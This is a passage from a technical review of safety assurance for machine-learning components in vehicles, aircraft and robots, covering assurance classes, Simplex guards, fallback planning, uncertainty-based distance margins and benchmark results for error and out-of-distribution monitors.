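- **A-posteriori:** they can check the requirement only while the system runs, or from its logs after an incident.
- **Non-analysable:** they can give no assurance at all.

The following questions assign a requirement to a class:

1. Can engineers analyse the AI component's behaviour? They need a check that reaches a verdict in reasonable time in enough cases, at the latest when the output appears. They must also be able to explore enough of the possible situations. If not, they go to question 4.
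2. Do they have models of the system and its surroundings that are accurate enough to predict the requirement, including how the situation changes over time? If not, they go to question 4.
3. Does the check always reach a verdict, and can they explore the situations fully, or at least well enough statistically? If so, the class is static. Otherwise it is monitor.
4. Is there a proof about the component, or at least a runtime check? A proof gives a-posteriori. A check gives a-posteriori only if the system can switch to a safe state or is not safety-critical. In all other cases, the requirement is non-analysable.

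Scheerer applied these questions to several published systems:

| System and requirement | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision adviser: no near collision | Static | Researchers can prove what advice the network may give and trace where it leads |
| Emergency brake: probability of success | Static | A few categories of brightness, distance and position cover all cases |
| Emergency brake: always keep a minimum distance | Monitor | Engineers cannot explore every relevant situation |
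| Robot arm beside a person: no collision | A-posteriori | There are too many situations to explore, but a planner checks each movement and can stop the arm |
| Steering network with 14 image conditions: probability of success | Non-analysable | The car cannot measure many of the conditions |

Scheerer ranks the classes from static, the most desirable, to non-analysable. The order reflects how early engineers can give an assurance, not how strong it is. For example, the robot's planner always keeps a verified safe movement in reserve and carries it out if it cannot verify a new one, much like the fallback in a Simplex design. This guarantee is stronger than a predicted success rate for an emergency brake, but it ranks lower. The proof for the collision adviser is both early and strong, but it requires analysing the network's internals, so it is unavailable for a strict black box.

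### The emergency brake with a perfect and an always-wrong detector

For the emergency brake, Scheerer draws on a method by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia that separates the detector's contribution to safety from that of the rest of the car. Engineers simulate the car over its range of speeds and distances, first with a detector that is always right and then with one that is always wrong. If the car keeps its distance even with the always-wrong detector, the detector does not affect safety in that situation. If the car gets too close even with the perfect detector, improving the detector will not help. The detector affects safety only in the remaining situations, where the car keeps its distance with the perfect detector but gets too close with the always-wrong one.

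Suppose a perfect detector recognises a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead, the car brakes at 5 m/s², and a simple radar brake without AI steps in at 20 m. This example ignores reaction times and requires only that the car not touch the obstacle. If the detector is always wrong, only the radar brake acts, and it can stop the car from speeds of up to √(2 × 5 × 20) = 14.1 m/s, or 51 km/h. With the perfect detector, the limit is √(2 × 5 × 50) = 22.4 m/s, or about 80 km/h. The detector's errors therefore matter only between 51 and 80 km/h. A radar brake that steps in at 30 m would raise the lower limit to 62 km/h, which narrows the range of speeds at which avoiding a collision depends on the AI.

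Engineers then look for the detector's errors inside this region. There are too many possible images to test them all, so Dreossi and colleagues restricted the search to desert roads with one other car, and varied only the car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness. They used a simplified stand-in for the detector to find which combinations were likely to cause mistakes.

The requirement passes Scheerer's first two questions. Engineers can check the three features at runtime, simulation models of braking are well established, and the system does not reconfigure itself. But the search cannot cover the whole region, so small parts remain where nobody knows whether the car will keep its distance, which puts the requirement in the monitor class. Replacing the requirement with an average probability of success over a few categories moves it to the static class, but only because an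 average is easier to predict than the outcome in each situation.

Two assumptions need checking. One is that the car can measure the other car's distance and sideways position even when the detector misses it, which requires a separate sensor. The other is that no real detector does worse than the always-wrong one. This is reasonable for an obstacle straight ahead, because braking earlier never brings the car closer to it. It is less certain for software that tracks moving objects, which could perform worse when the detector keeps changing its answer, as it did in the Arizona crash, than when it makes a consistent error.

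Scheerer calls the classification highly subjective. The questions use terms such as "reasonable time" and "sufficient" accuracy without setting thresholds, and Scheerer answered them from published papers without consulting experts in each field, so other engineers could place the same brake in a different class. The questions are probably most useful for finding badly chosen requirements. Scheerer suggests that a low class is a reason to split a requirement into parts that are easier to analyse.

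### Adapting while the system runs

Engineers can also keep such a model in the running system. In Scheerer's design, the system measures the current conditions and looks up the component's probability of error. If that probability exceeds a limit, the system changes its own configuration, for example by switching on an image filter or swapping in a more robust network. MoDALAS, a framework by Langford, Cheng and colleagues, uses a model of the system's goals to evaluate at runtime whether the learned component can be expected to meet them, and adapts the system if not.

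Scheerer simulated this for a robot arm that helps a person assemble parts and uses a network to detect objects. The system could turn on a noise filter or switch to a slower but more robust network. One strategy made these changes when noise or brightness became a problem, another made them at random, and a third never made them. Over about 15,000 simulated states, the predicted success probabilities added up to 13,832 for the first strategy, 13,885 for the random one and 13,659 for the one that made no changes.

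Random changes probably did better because they turned on the robust options more often. But the random strategy ranked last on a second measure, the expected reward, which Scheerer attributes to too few samples. When the score also counted response time, the fixed system did best with 1.92 out of 2, compared with 1.70 for the deliberate strategy and 1.68 for the random one. *Towards classes of architectural dependability assurance for machine-learning-based systems* had argued that self-adaptive systems are better suited to safeguarding machine learning, but in this example the extra machinery was not worthwhile. The result depends heavily on Scheerer's assumptions about the error rates of both networks, the filter's success rate and the behaviour of the surroundings.

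*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a test with more realistic data on an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers. The requirement is to stay within 2 m of the centreline.

The researchers built a separate probabilistic model that calculates how likely the aircraft is to be within this limit, now and over the next two seconds. It combines the network's latest estimates, the aircraft's previous position, a check for unusual images and a second learned component that uses the same camera image. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the model treats the requirement as violated. The system uses the probability to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop.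 The team chose the 30% threshold by engineering judgement, to avoid both leaving the runway and stopping too often.

The model was tested in a commercial flight simulator, under conditions absent from both its own training data and the network's. The table compares it with using the network's distance estimate alone. The first three rows use a network trained on afternoon images, and the last two use a network trained on different data.

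| Test conditions | Violations recognised by the network | Violations recognised by the model | Safe positions recognised by the network | Safe positions recognised by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

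The biggest improvement came at 12:15 under an overcast sky, when the network missed almost every violation and the model caught nearly all of them, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the safe positions. In clear weather at 11:45, the model missed a fifth of the violations.

Asaadi and colleagues say they are cautiously optimistic and acknowledge that the validation is not exhaustive. The model learned from about 37,000 images from the same simulator, so the results do not show how well it would work with a real camera or at an unfamiliar airport. It is an unassured guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, and because part of it is learned from the same kind of images as the network, both could fail on the same scene.

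The researchers designed the model to become less certain when its inputs differ from its training data, by spreading the probability evenly over the possible positions. This is sensible, but it does not fit well with the 30% threshold. The model divides the runway's width into nine bands, two of which lie outside the limit. If the probability is spread evenly over all nine, the probability of a violation is 2/9, or 22%, and by the threshold alone the aircraft would still count as safe. A 20% threshold would catch this case but cause more unnecessary stops.

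## Simulation experiments with constraints and fallbacks

A fixed threshold, like the 30% limit for the taxiing aircraft, is one way to act on an uncertainty estimate. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways in a simulated platoon, where one vehicle closely follows another under automatic control. The follower must be able to stop if the leader brakes hard, but too long a gap wastes road space. The leader's braking depends on how well its tyres grip the road, which an AI component estimates as a friction coefficient.

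### Four ways to use a doubtful estimate

The follower's minimum safe distance comes from a published rule for self-driving cars:

d = v_F·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)² / 2b_F − v_L² / 2b_L,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, a is its maximum acceleration, b_F is the braking it can count on, and b_L is the hardest the leader might brake. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance if it accelerates until it reacts. The last term is the leader's stopping distance. Tyre grip limits b_L to μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s².

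An estimate of μ that is too low is dangerous, because the follower then expects the leader to take longer to stop than it really does, and drives too close. Without an estimate, the follower has to assume the highest possible friction, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1. They tested four ways of using the estimate:

- An uncertainty supervisor receives one friction value and the probability that it is too low. If this probability exceeds a fixed threshold, the supervisor replaces the value with the worst case of 1.1.
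- An adaptive uncertainty supervisor works in the same way, but its threshold depends on the situation. In the simulation, the threshold was one in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and one in a million otherwise.
- A safety margin selector receives a full probability distribution for the friction. It chooses the lowest value whose probability of being too low is within a fixed threshold.
- An adaptive safety margin selector combines the full distribution with a threshold that depends on the situation.

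Suppose the component estimates a friction of 0.8, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a threshold of one in a million, the margin selector must add 4.75 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives 0.895. If both vehicles travel at 70 km/h and the follower reacts in 0.1 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 6.4 m/s², the follower must stay 10.6 m behind the leader. The worst-case friction would require 14.6 m. A follower that used the estimate without a margin would keep only 8.0 m, but the estimate would be too low half the time.

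The simulation covered speeds from 60 to 80 km/h and roads from dry asphalt to ice. A driver supervised the system half the time. The table shows the average minimum safe distance for a fast automatic controller and for one with a reaction time closer to a human's.

| How the follower sets the leader's friction | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
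| AI estimate with the same uncertainty in every situation | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best method saves 4.31 m with either reaction time, because the reaction time affects only the follower's stopping distance. This is 29% for the fast controller and 13% for the slow one. Nearly half of the saving comes from using the full distribution, which shortens the distance by about 2 m compared with a supervisor. A supervisor can only accept a value or fall back to 1.1, while a margin selector can choose any value in between.

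Adapting the threshold saves only about another 0.3 m. Engineers could also use it to weaken the safety requirement by dividing driving into many narrow situations that each seem to carry little risk. Groß and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, forbids this.

### When the estimate brings no benefit

If the estimate is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, none of the four methods improves on the worst case. Adding 4.75 standard deviations gives a friction of 1.375, which is above the physical limit, so the follower has to assume 1.1. An inaccurate component therefore gives no benefit under a strict threshold, however well the rest of the system handles its uncertainty. With a very accurate component, the choice of threshold makes little difference.

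The simulation used assumed errors instead of a real friction estimator. Groß and colleagues took these errors to be normally distributed, with a standard deviation between 0.02 on the best roads and 0.075 on ice, and gave the four methods the correct distribution. The results therefore show how much distance a component of a given accuracy could save, but not whether such a component exists. The weather data were also rough. The assumed numbers of dry, rainy, snowy and icy days add up to 465 a year, so they can only serve as relative weights.

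In practice, engineers would have to estimate the error distribution, and a threshold of one in a million would require millions of calibration cases. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), which discusses the same four methods for aircraft, warns that these methods depend on trustworthy uncertainty estimates. A component can be wrong with high confidence when its input has been manipulated or is unlike the training data. If this happens to one estimate in 10,000, the true error rate is at least 100 times a threshold of one in a million.

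Groß and colleagues do not specify how errors are linked over time. As with missed pedestrians, the same error rate can have very different consequences depending on this link. At ten estimates a second, an isolated error lasts a tenth of a second, but a series of errors with a shared cause could make the follower drive too close for an hour.

The simulation also assumed that every other quantity in the formula was either exact or a worst case. If an AI component also estimated the follower's braking, engineers could divide the permitted uncertainty between the two estimates, but each would then need a larger margin. Combining the uncertainties in the formula and applying the threshold to the resulting distance would waste less of the permitted uncertainty, but engineers would need to know how the two errors are related.

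### A guard that uses the AI's lane detection

*Synergistic Simplex* gives a conventional guard more information so that the guard stops the car less often, whereas the platoon study changed how the system used an uncertain value. Bansal and colleagues tested this approach in the CARLA driving simulator with a learned driving model called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each of two scenarios ten times without a guard, ten times with the original lidar guard, and ten times with a guard that also used the AI's lane detection.

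In the first scenario, a stationary obstacle was in the car's lane. The unguarded car hit it in all ten runs, while both guards prevented every collision. No car finished the route, because the simulation ended when the guard stopped the car.

In the second scenario, the obstacle stood in the next lane, close to the car's path. None of the cars hit it, but the original guard stopped the car in nine of ten runs. With lane detection, the guard braked only for obstacles in the car's own lane, released the throttle for those in a neighbouring lane and ignored the rest. This reduced the stops to three. Completed runs took about 15 s with either guard, compared with 10.5 s for the unguarded car, which exceeded the speed at which the guard could guarantee a stop.

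Ten runs without a collision show only that, with 95% confidence, the collision rate in that scenario is below 26%. The proof behind the guard is much stronger evidence, and the runs mainly check that the software matches the proof. The lane results are more informative because the proof does not show how many unnecessary stops the extra information prevents. However, the researchers assumed that the lane detection was correct, so the experiment measured the benefit of using it but not the danger of its errors.

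The second part of the design lets the AI propose a new action when the guard rejects its first one. TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints from outside, so Bansal and colleagues tested this with a different planner in a different simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, typically because the planner had begun to change lanes before the guard needed to brake. They contrast this with the first CARLA scenario, where no car finished, but because the simulator and planner also differed, the comparison does not show how many runs were completed because of the second proposal.

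### Keeping the fallback within reach

All these designs need a fallback that still works when the AI fails. Braking in front of an obstacle is relatively simple, but a drone that loses its vision over a busy road can neither continue safely nor land where it is. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address this by planning the fallback before the system needs it. Their method uses model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again:

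1. The controller makes a normal plan for the task and a fallback plan that uses only measurements available without the AI, such as speed.
2. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, a set of states in which the system can remain safe without the AI. It must get there despite any disturbance or perception error within stated limits.
3. Both plans must begin with the same action, which the system carries out.
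4. If the monitor then detects that perception has failed, the system continues with the fallback plan it has already made. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

The shared first action is important because the failure may be detected only after the system has acted. If the normal plan began with a different action, it could take the system to a state from which the fallback plan no longer works.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it was not allowed to land. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the vision failed had to land on the road. The new controller first kept a landing place on the near side within reach. It slowed down at the road and crossed only when it had found a way to reach the far side even if its vision failed on the way. The safeguard made the drone fly more cautiously even before anything had gone wrong. This simulation used a perfect monitor,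 so it tested only the planning.

Sinha and colleagues tested a realistic monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft used a network to estimate its position and direction from camera images. They trained this network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but also tested it in rain, snow and darkness. The monitor was a second network that reconstructed each camera image, and a poor reconstruction suggested that the image was unlike the training data. The fallback was to brake the aircraft to a halt.

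Conformal prediction determined when the monitor should raise an alarm. Successive images in a run are too similar to count as independent cases, so calibration used only the first image, if any, in each of 100 runs for which the perception error exceeded the permitted limit. In 900 further runs, the rate of missed failures stayed within the guaranteed bound. With a permitted risk of 5%, there were almost no false alarms. With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the stops prevented it from leaving.

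The number of failures in the calibration data limits the guarantee. If perception failed in N calibration runs, the method cannot guarantee a risk below 1/(N + 1), except by raising an alarm every time. Guaranteeing a risk below 5% therefore requires at least 20 failures, and a risk below one in a million requires a million. The guarantee also weakens if conditions differ from those in the calibration runs. In addition, the system cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so even a false alarm ends the trip.

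A fallback can also come too late or be too weak. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that could make it fail its mission without crashing, for example by skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex guard that checked only for driving hazards left the success rate at 44%, the same as without a guard. With a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission, the car succeeded in 73% of 108 runs.

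Predicting further ahead also reduced the number of interventions. When the monitor predicted one step ahead, it activated the fallback about 17 times per run and the success rate was 52%. With four steps, it did so about five times per run and the success rate was 72%, because it acted while the car could still recover. In the main comparison, all 30 failures occurred even though the system had activated the fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane. Of those 30 runs, 24 also involved a driving safety failure. The commands in these runs came from a planner with explicit rules. A smaller test with a learned driving policy gave similar results, with the success rate rising from 28% to 75% over 36 runs for each method.

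### What safeguards cost in performance

A safeguard can slow the same robot, with the same AI component, much more on one path than on another. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) simulated a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. A learned controller steered the robot, and the fallback was a simple conventional controller with a speed limit of 0.5 m/s. On a gently curved path, the safeguard hardly changed the robot's speed. On a path with sharp corners, it reduced the robot's largest deviation from 1.375 m to 0.708 m but made the robot a third slower.

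The table compares these costs with those in the CARLA experiment and the worked platoon example.

| Experiment | AI without a safeguard | AI with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a curved path | 0.544 m/s | 0.543 m/s |
| Robot on a path with sharp corners | 0.730 m/s | 0.492 m/s |
| Car passing an obstacle in the next lane, lidar guard | 10 of 10 runs completed | 1 of 10 runs completed |
| Same car, guard with lane detection | 10 of 10 runs completed | 7 of 10 runs completed |
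| Vehicle following another on a dry road | 8.0 m distance | 10.6 m distance |

These measures are too different to combine into a single figure, but the causes of the performance losses are clear. The robot loses almost no performance on the curved path because the learned controller stays within the region the fallback can handle. The lidar guard causes a large loss because it cannot distinguish a harmless obstacle from a dangerous one. In the platoon, the follower always keeps an extra margin, even when the AI estimate is right.

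The rule for returning control also slowed the robot's progress around corners. After each takeover, the fallback kept control for at least 12.45 s, the longest time it had needed to stabilise the robot in earlier simulations. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m in that time, and the straight sections were only 7.5 or 10 m long, so the robot spent much of the route under the fallback's control.

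A guarded AI sometimes needs to be compared with a system that uses no AI, since the unguarded AI may be too dangerous to use. On the path with sharp corners, the fallback controller alone averaged 0.490 m/s, and adding the guarded AI made the robot only 0.002 m/s faster. Regulated Pure Pursuit, another conventional controller, was clearly the better choice for this task, as it reached 0.949 m/s and strayed no more than 0.734 m from the path. The platoon study makes the more useful comparison with a system that doesn't use the AI estimate, and it showed a benefit from the safeguarded AI.

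Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to keep the AI in control more of the time by using several fallback controllers. They calculate in advance which states each fallback can recover from on paths of different curvature. At runtime, the monitor considers only the curvatures the robot could meet during recovery, and lets the AI continue if at least one fallback could still take over. Fallbacks can also hand over to one another during a recovery. The AI regains control once the robot is close enough to its path, rather than after a fixed time.

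### From simulation to physical machines

Simulation lets researchers repeat the same dangerous event with and without a safeguard. Sinha and colleagues could count how many stops had been necessary because they could calculate where the aircraft would have gone without stopping. Researchers can also make perception fail in every run. Doing this on a public road would be unethical, and failures that occur naturally are too rare to wait for. But if researchers choose how often and in what way the AI fails, they cannot learn from the results how often it will fail in use.

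A simulation also relies on assumptions about how the machine moves, and the 2025 path-tracking study shows how these can affect a safety margin. Jäger and colleagues first used a simple model to simulate the fallback almost 1.2 million times on 100 random paths. They concluded that the robot would stray no more than 0.681 m from the path if the fallback took over in time. In a more detailed simulator, the robot strayed 0.936 m when controlled by a deliberately undertrained AI with its safeguard. This was within the 1 m requirement but 37% above the predicted maximum. Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to sharp corners that the earlier analysis had not covered.

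Their 2026 study therefore uses three stages. The first is a simulation with the same equations as the safety analysis, in which the monitor needs to predict only one control step ahead. The second uses the Gazebo robot simulator, which adds physical effects that the equations leave out, to find how far ahead the monitor must predict. The third checks this figure on a physical robot, where they report that it was close to the prediction length required. The monitor took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most to decide, less than 10% of the control period.

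In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks in simulation and tested them with Simplex safeguards on two physical machines. The first was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm must keep upright. They calculated a region from which a simple controller could restore its balance. If the pendulum left this region, for example after a push, the simple controller took over until the rod was nearly steady, then returned control to the network. A monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. The longest measured delay was 3.976 ms, just within the 4 ms available.

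A Simplex guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state before allowing an action, but the pendulum's monitor did not do this. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could in principle move the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They accepted this risk because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also varied the pendulum model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable state on the edge of the region. This is reasonable evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but it does not replace the missing prediction.

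The second machine was a small rover that drove through a corridor about 2 m wide. Its safeguard, which used only lidar, limited the speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as an obstacle came closer, and finally ordered a stop. After a stop, a person had to let the rover continue. The team set the distances for these steps by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. The rover stopped in time when it drove towards a wall at nearly 3 m/s, its top speed. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safeguard ordered a stop within 100 ms.

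The team made the side safety distances smaller because larger ones would have caused many false alarms in the narrow corridor. They considered this safe because the network could not request more than 1 m/s. In a simulated attack, they doubled that limit, and the safeguard slowed the rover enough for it to finish the course without a collision. But the reasoning behind the side distances still depends on a speed limit inside the untrusted part of the system. Engineers could remove this dependence by enforcing the limit in the part that contains the safeguard.

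## Benchmark tests of error detectors, with and without access to the model

Some of the simulated safeguards, including the one for the drone above the road, relied on a perfect monitor. Real monitors miss some errors and raise false alarms. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of inputs with known correct answers, to measure how often this happens. Some monitors they test use only the AI component's inputs and outputs, while others also read its internal states. Comparing the two kinds can show what engineers lose by treating the component as a black box.

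### Scoring a monitor

Suppose an AI component gets 1% of its outputs wrong. A monitor catches 90% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, the numbers are:

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the fallback | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Accepted | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The fallback handles about 5.9% of all outputs, and only 15% of these were wrong. Among accepted outputs, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.11%. In general, if p is the component's error rate, r the share of errors caught and f the false alarm rate, the error rate among accepted outputs is

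p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

As the component gets better, a larger share of interventions is unnecessary. If the component is wrong on only one output in 10,000, the same monitor still sends 5% of outputs to the fallback, but only about one in 560 of these is wrong. At ten images a second, the monitor raises a false alarm every two seconds, which is too often for drivers to tolerate from an emergency brake.

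Most monitors calculate a score for each output, and engineers choose the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC, the probability that a random wrong output gets a higher alarm score than a random correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC covers every threshold, including those that cause far too many false alarms, so a monitor with a high AUROC may not be useful at a tolerable false alarm rate.

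### Detectors that use only inputs and outputs

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the component's own confidence score is low. It works only if the supplier exposes that score. According to the review of earlier work in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations found that more elaborate scores rarely catch errors better than plain confidence and closely related scores. In a benchmark on medical images from changed conditions, no score was best everywhere.

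Another approach is the one that Sinha and colleagues used for their taxiing aircraft, in which a separate network, an autoencoder, compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. The alarm score is the reconstruction error. For an image with width W, height H and C colour channels, *MarMot* (2023) gives it as

u = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x − x′)²,

where x is a value in the original image, x′ is the corresponding value in the reconstruction, and the sum covers all pixels and channels.

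A third type of detector measures how far an input is from the training data. Engineers without access to the component can compare simple properties such as brightness. Disagreement among several models is another warning sign, but it doesn't reveal errors that the models share.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, an influential early reconstruction-based monitor. The monitor predicted when a simulated self-driving car was about to misbehave, and its accuracy was still quite high six seconds ahead. The researchers warned that this may be partly an artefact of their test tracks, where conditions worsened smoothly. SelfOracle also caught more failures than DeepRoad, an earlier input checker, with fewer false alarms and much less computation.

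*Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) instead used the network's own uncertainty to decide when to switch to a safe state, and tested this on four subjects. A follow-up comparison, *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), concluded that the choice of uncertainty measure is not critical. It recommended groups of models where computing power allows, and stressed that developers should assess and improve their monitors in use.

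### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Detectors based on reconstruction or distance look for unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution. A safeguard needs to catch wrong answers, and unfamiliar inputs only partly overlap with those. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of its ordinary test images and still right on 80.4% when their brightness was doubled. A detector that rejected every brightened image would therefore reject a correct answer about four times out of five. It would also accept the ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that errors can occur within the intended operating conditions because, for example, a traffic sign can be so rare in the training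 images that the model never learns it.

Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting unfamiliar inputs catches a network's errors. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using the known origin of each image, and combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, had changes such as blur, or contained small alterations designed to fool the network. The detector should do best in tests with new kinds of objects, because the network cannot be right about them, but it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these tests. It did worse in tests with the other two types. Real monitors also ranked differently when scored on detecting unfamiliar inputs than when scored on detecting errors.

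Real detectors often fail even to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier does not require it to learn the features that would reveal such inputs. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for cats and dogs were very similar because it had never been trained to distinguish them. A standard detector that measures distance in these features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence scores have a similar weakness because they measure uncertainty about which known label is right. A classifier for cars and trucks can confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

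Part of the difficulty is that the detector learns only from familiar examples, so it has to draw a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs without seeing any unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that learning such a detector is impossible in several settings, but also finds conditions under which it is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that it can be impossible even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples.

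The problem is solvable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then use a simple rule, which is to accept an input if it lies within τ of a training example and reject it otherwise. With this rule, it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises false alarms less often as the number of training examples grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, then for any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of examples is enough.

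That number can be enormous. If ten examples cover the range of one property, covering every combination of 20 such properties takes 10²⁰ examples. Nobody knows a suitable τ for road scenes, and there may be none, since a new type of sign can look very much like an old one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the test data happen to be well separated. If so, a good benchmark result is little evidence that a detector will work on inputs that resemble the training data more closely.

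### Reading the model's activations

A network processes an input in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are its activations. An activation monitor records these numbers during training and looks for unusual ones in use. In a common version, engineers run the network on training examples, keep the activations from correct answers, and sort them into groups. The lowest and highest values of each number in a group define a box. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if the activations lie outside all the boxes. Guérin and colleagues found that excluding activations from wrong answers raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%.

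*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared such a monitor with two external ones on the same task. A network had to draw a box around the runway in synthetic images of an aircraft's approach. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network failed on 20.2% of the images under a strict standard for how closely the box had to match the runway.

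The first external monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the intended operating conditions. The second compared each image's brightness, saturation, edges and general complexity with those of the training images, and rejected extreme values. The third monitor drew boxes around the activations in the network's last layer before the output. The table restates the results as shares of wrong and correct outputs.

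| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms among correct outputs | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Both external monitors rejected wrong and correct outputs at nearly the same rate, so they performed about as well as rejecting images at random. Only the activation monitor rejected errors much more often than correct outputs. Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors, but they also rejected so many correct outputs that the error rate among accepted outputs was hardly lower than with the activation monitor alone. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind still reject too many good outputs for safety-critical systems. Checking the operating conditions is still worthwhile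 because it keeps the component in the situations for which engineers have test evidence.

The activation monitor did much worse on damaged images. With the heaviest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images, and the activation monitor caught only about 6% of these failures. The image-property monitor caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image. With the lightest noise, the network was right on 68% of images, but the image-property monitor rejected nearly all of those.

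*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check for a similar task. Researchers first identify the internal features that the network relies on to estimate the aircraft's position. The monitor rejects an output if these features are absent, even when the image looks normal and the output has high confidence.

### Probes and a robot that falls behind

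A probe is a small model that estimates a particular quantity from a network's activations. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, used one to monitor π0.5, a large model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Their probe estimates the share of the task that remains from a weighted sum of the activations. Training it requires only recordings of successful runs. For a successful run of T seconds, the correct value after t seconds is 1 − t/T.

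At runtime, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the value expected at that time. If successful runs last 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the robot is 30 percentage points behind, and the monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold. Errors that barely change the activations are harder to catch this way. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that this is why the probe struggled in tests on a physical robot when the robot spilled coffee beans, which took up only a small part of the image.

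One benchmark compared the probe with other monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, across six tasks. In a second test, most of the monitors were trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, for all 20 ways of dividing the tasks. The table shows the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| What the monitor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
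| Novelty of the camera image | 0.874 | 0.661 | 0.25 ms |
| Uncertainty of the planned actions | 0.793 | 0.843 | 1.1 ms |
| Video of the robot, judged by a large external model | 0.922 | not tested | 550 ms |
| Novelty of the activations | 0.904 | 0.634 | 0.17 ms |
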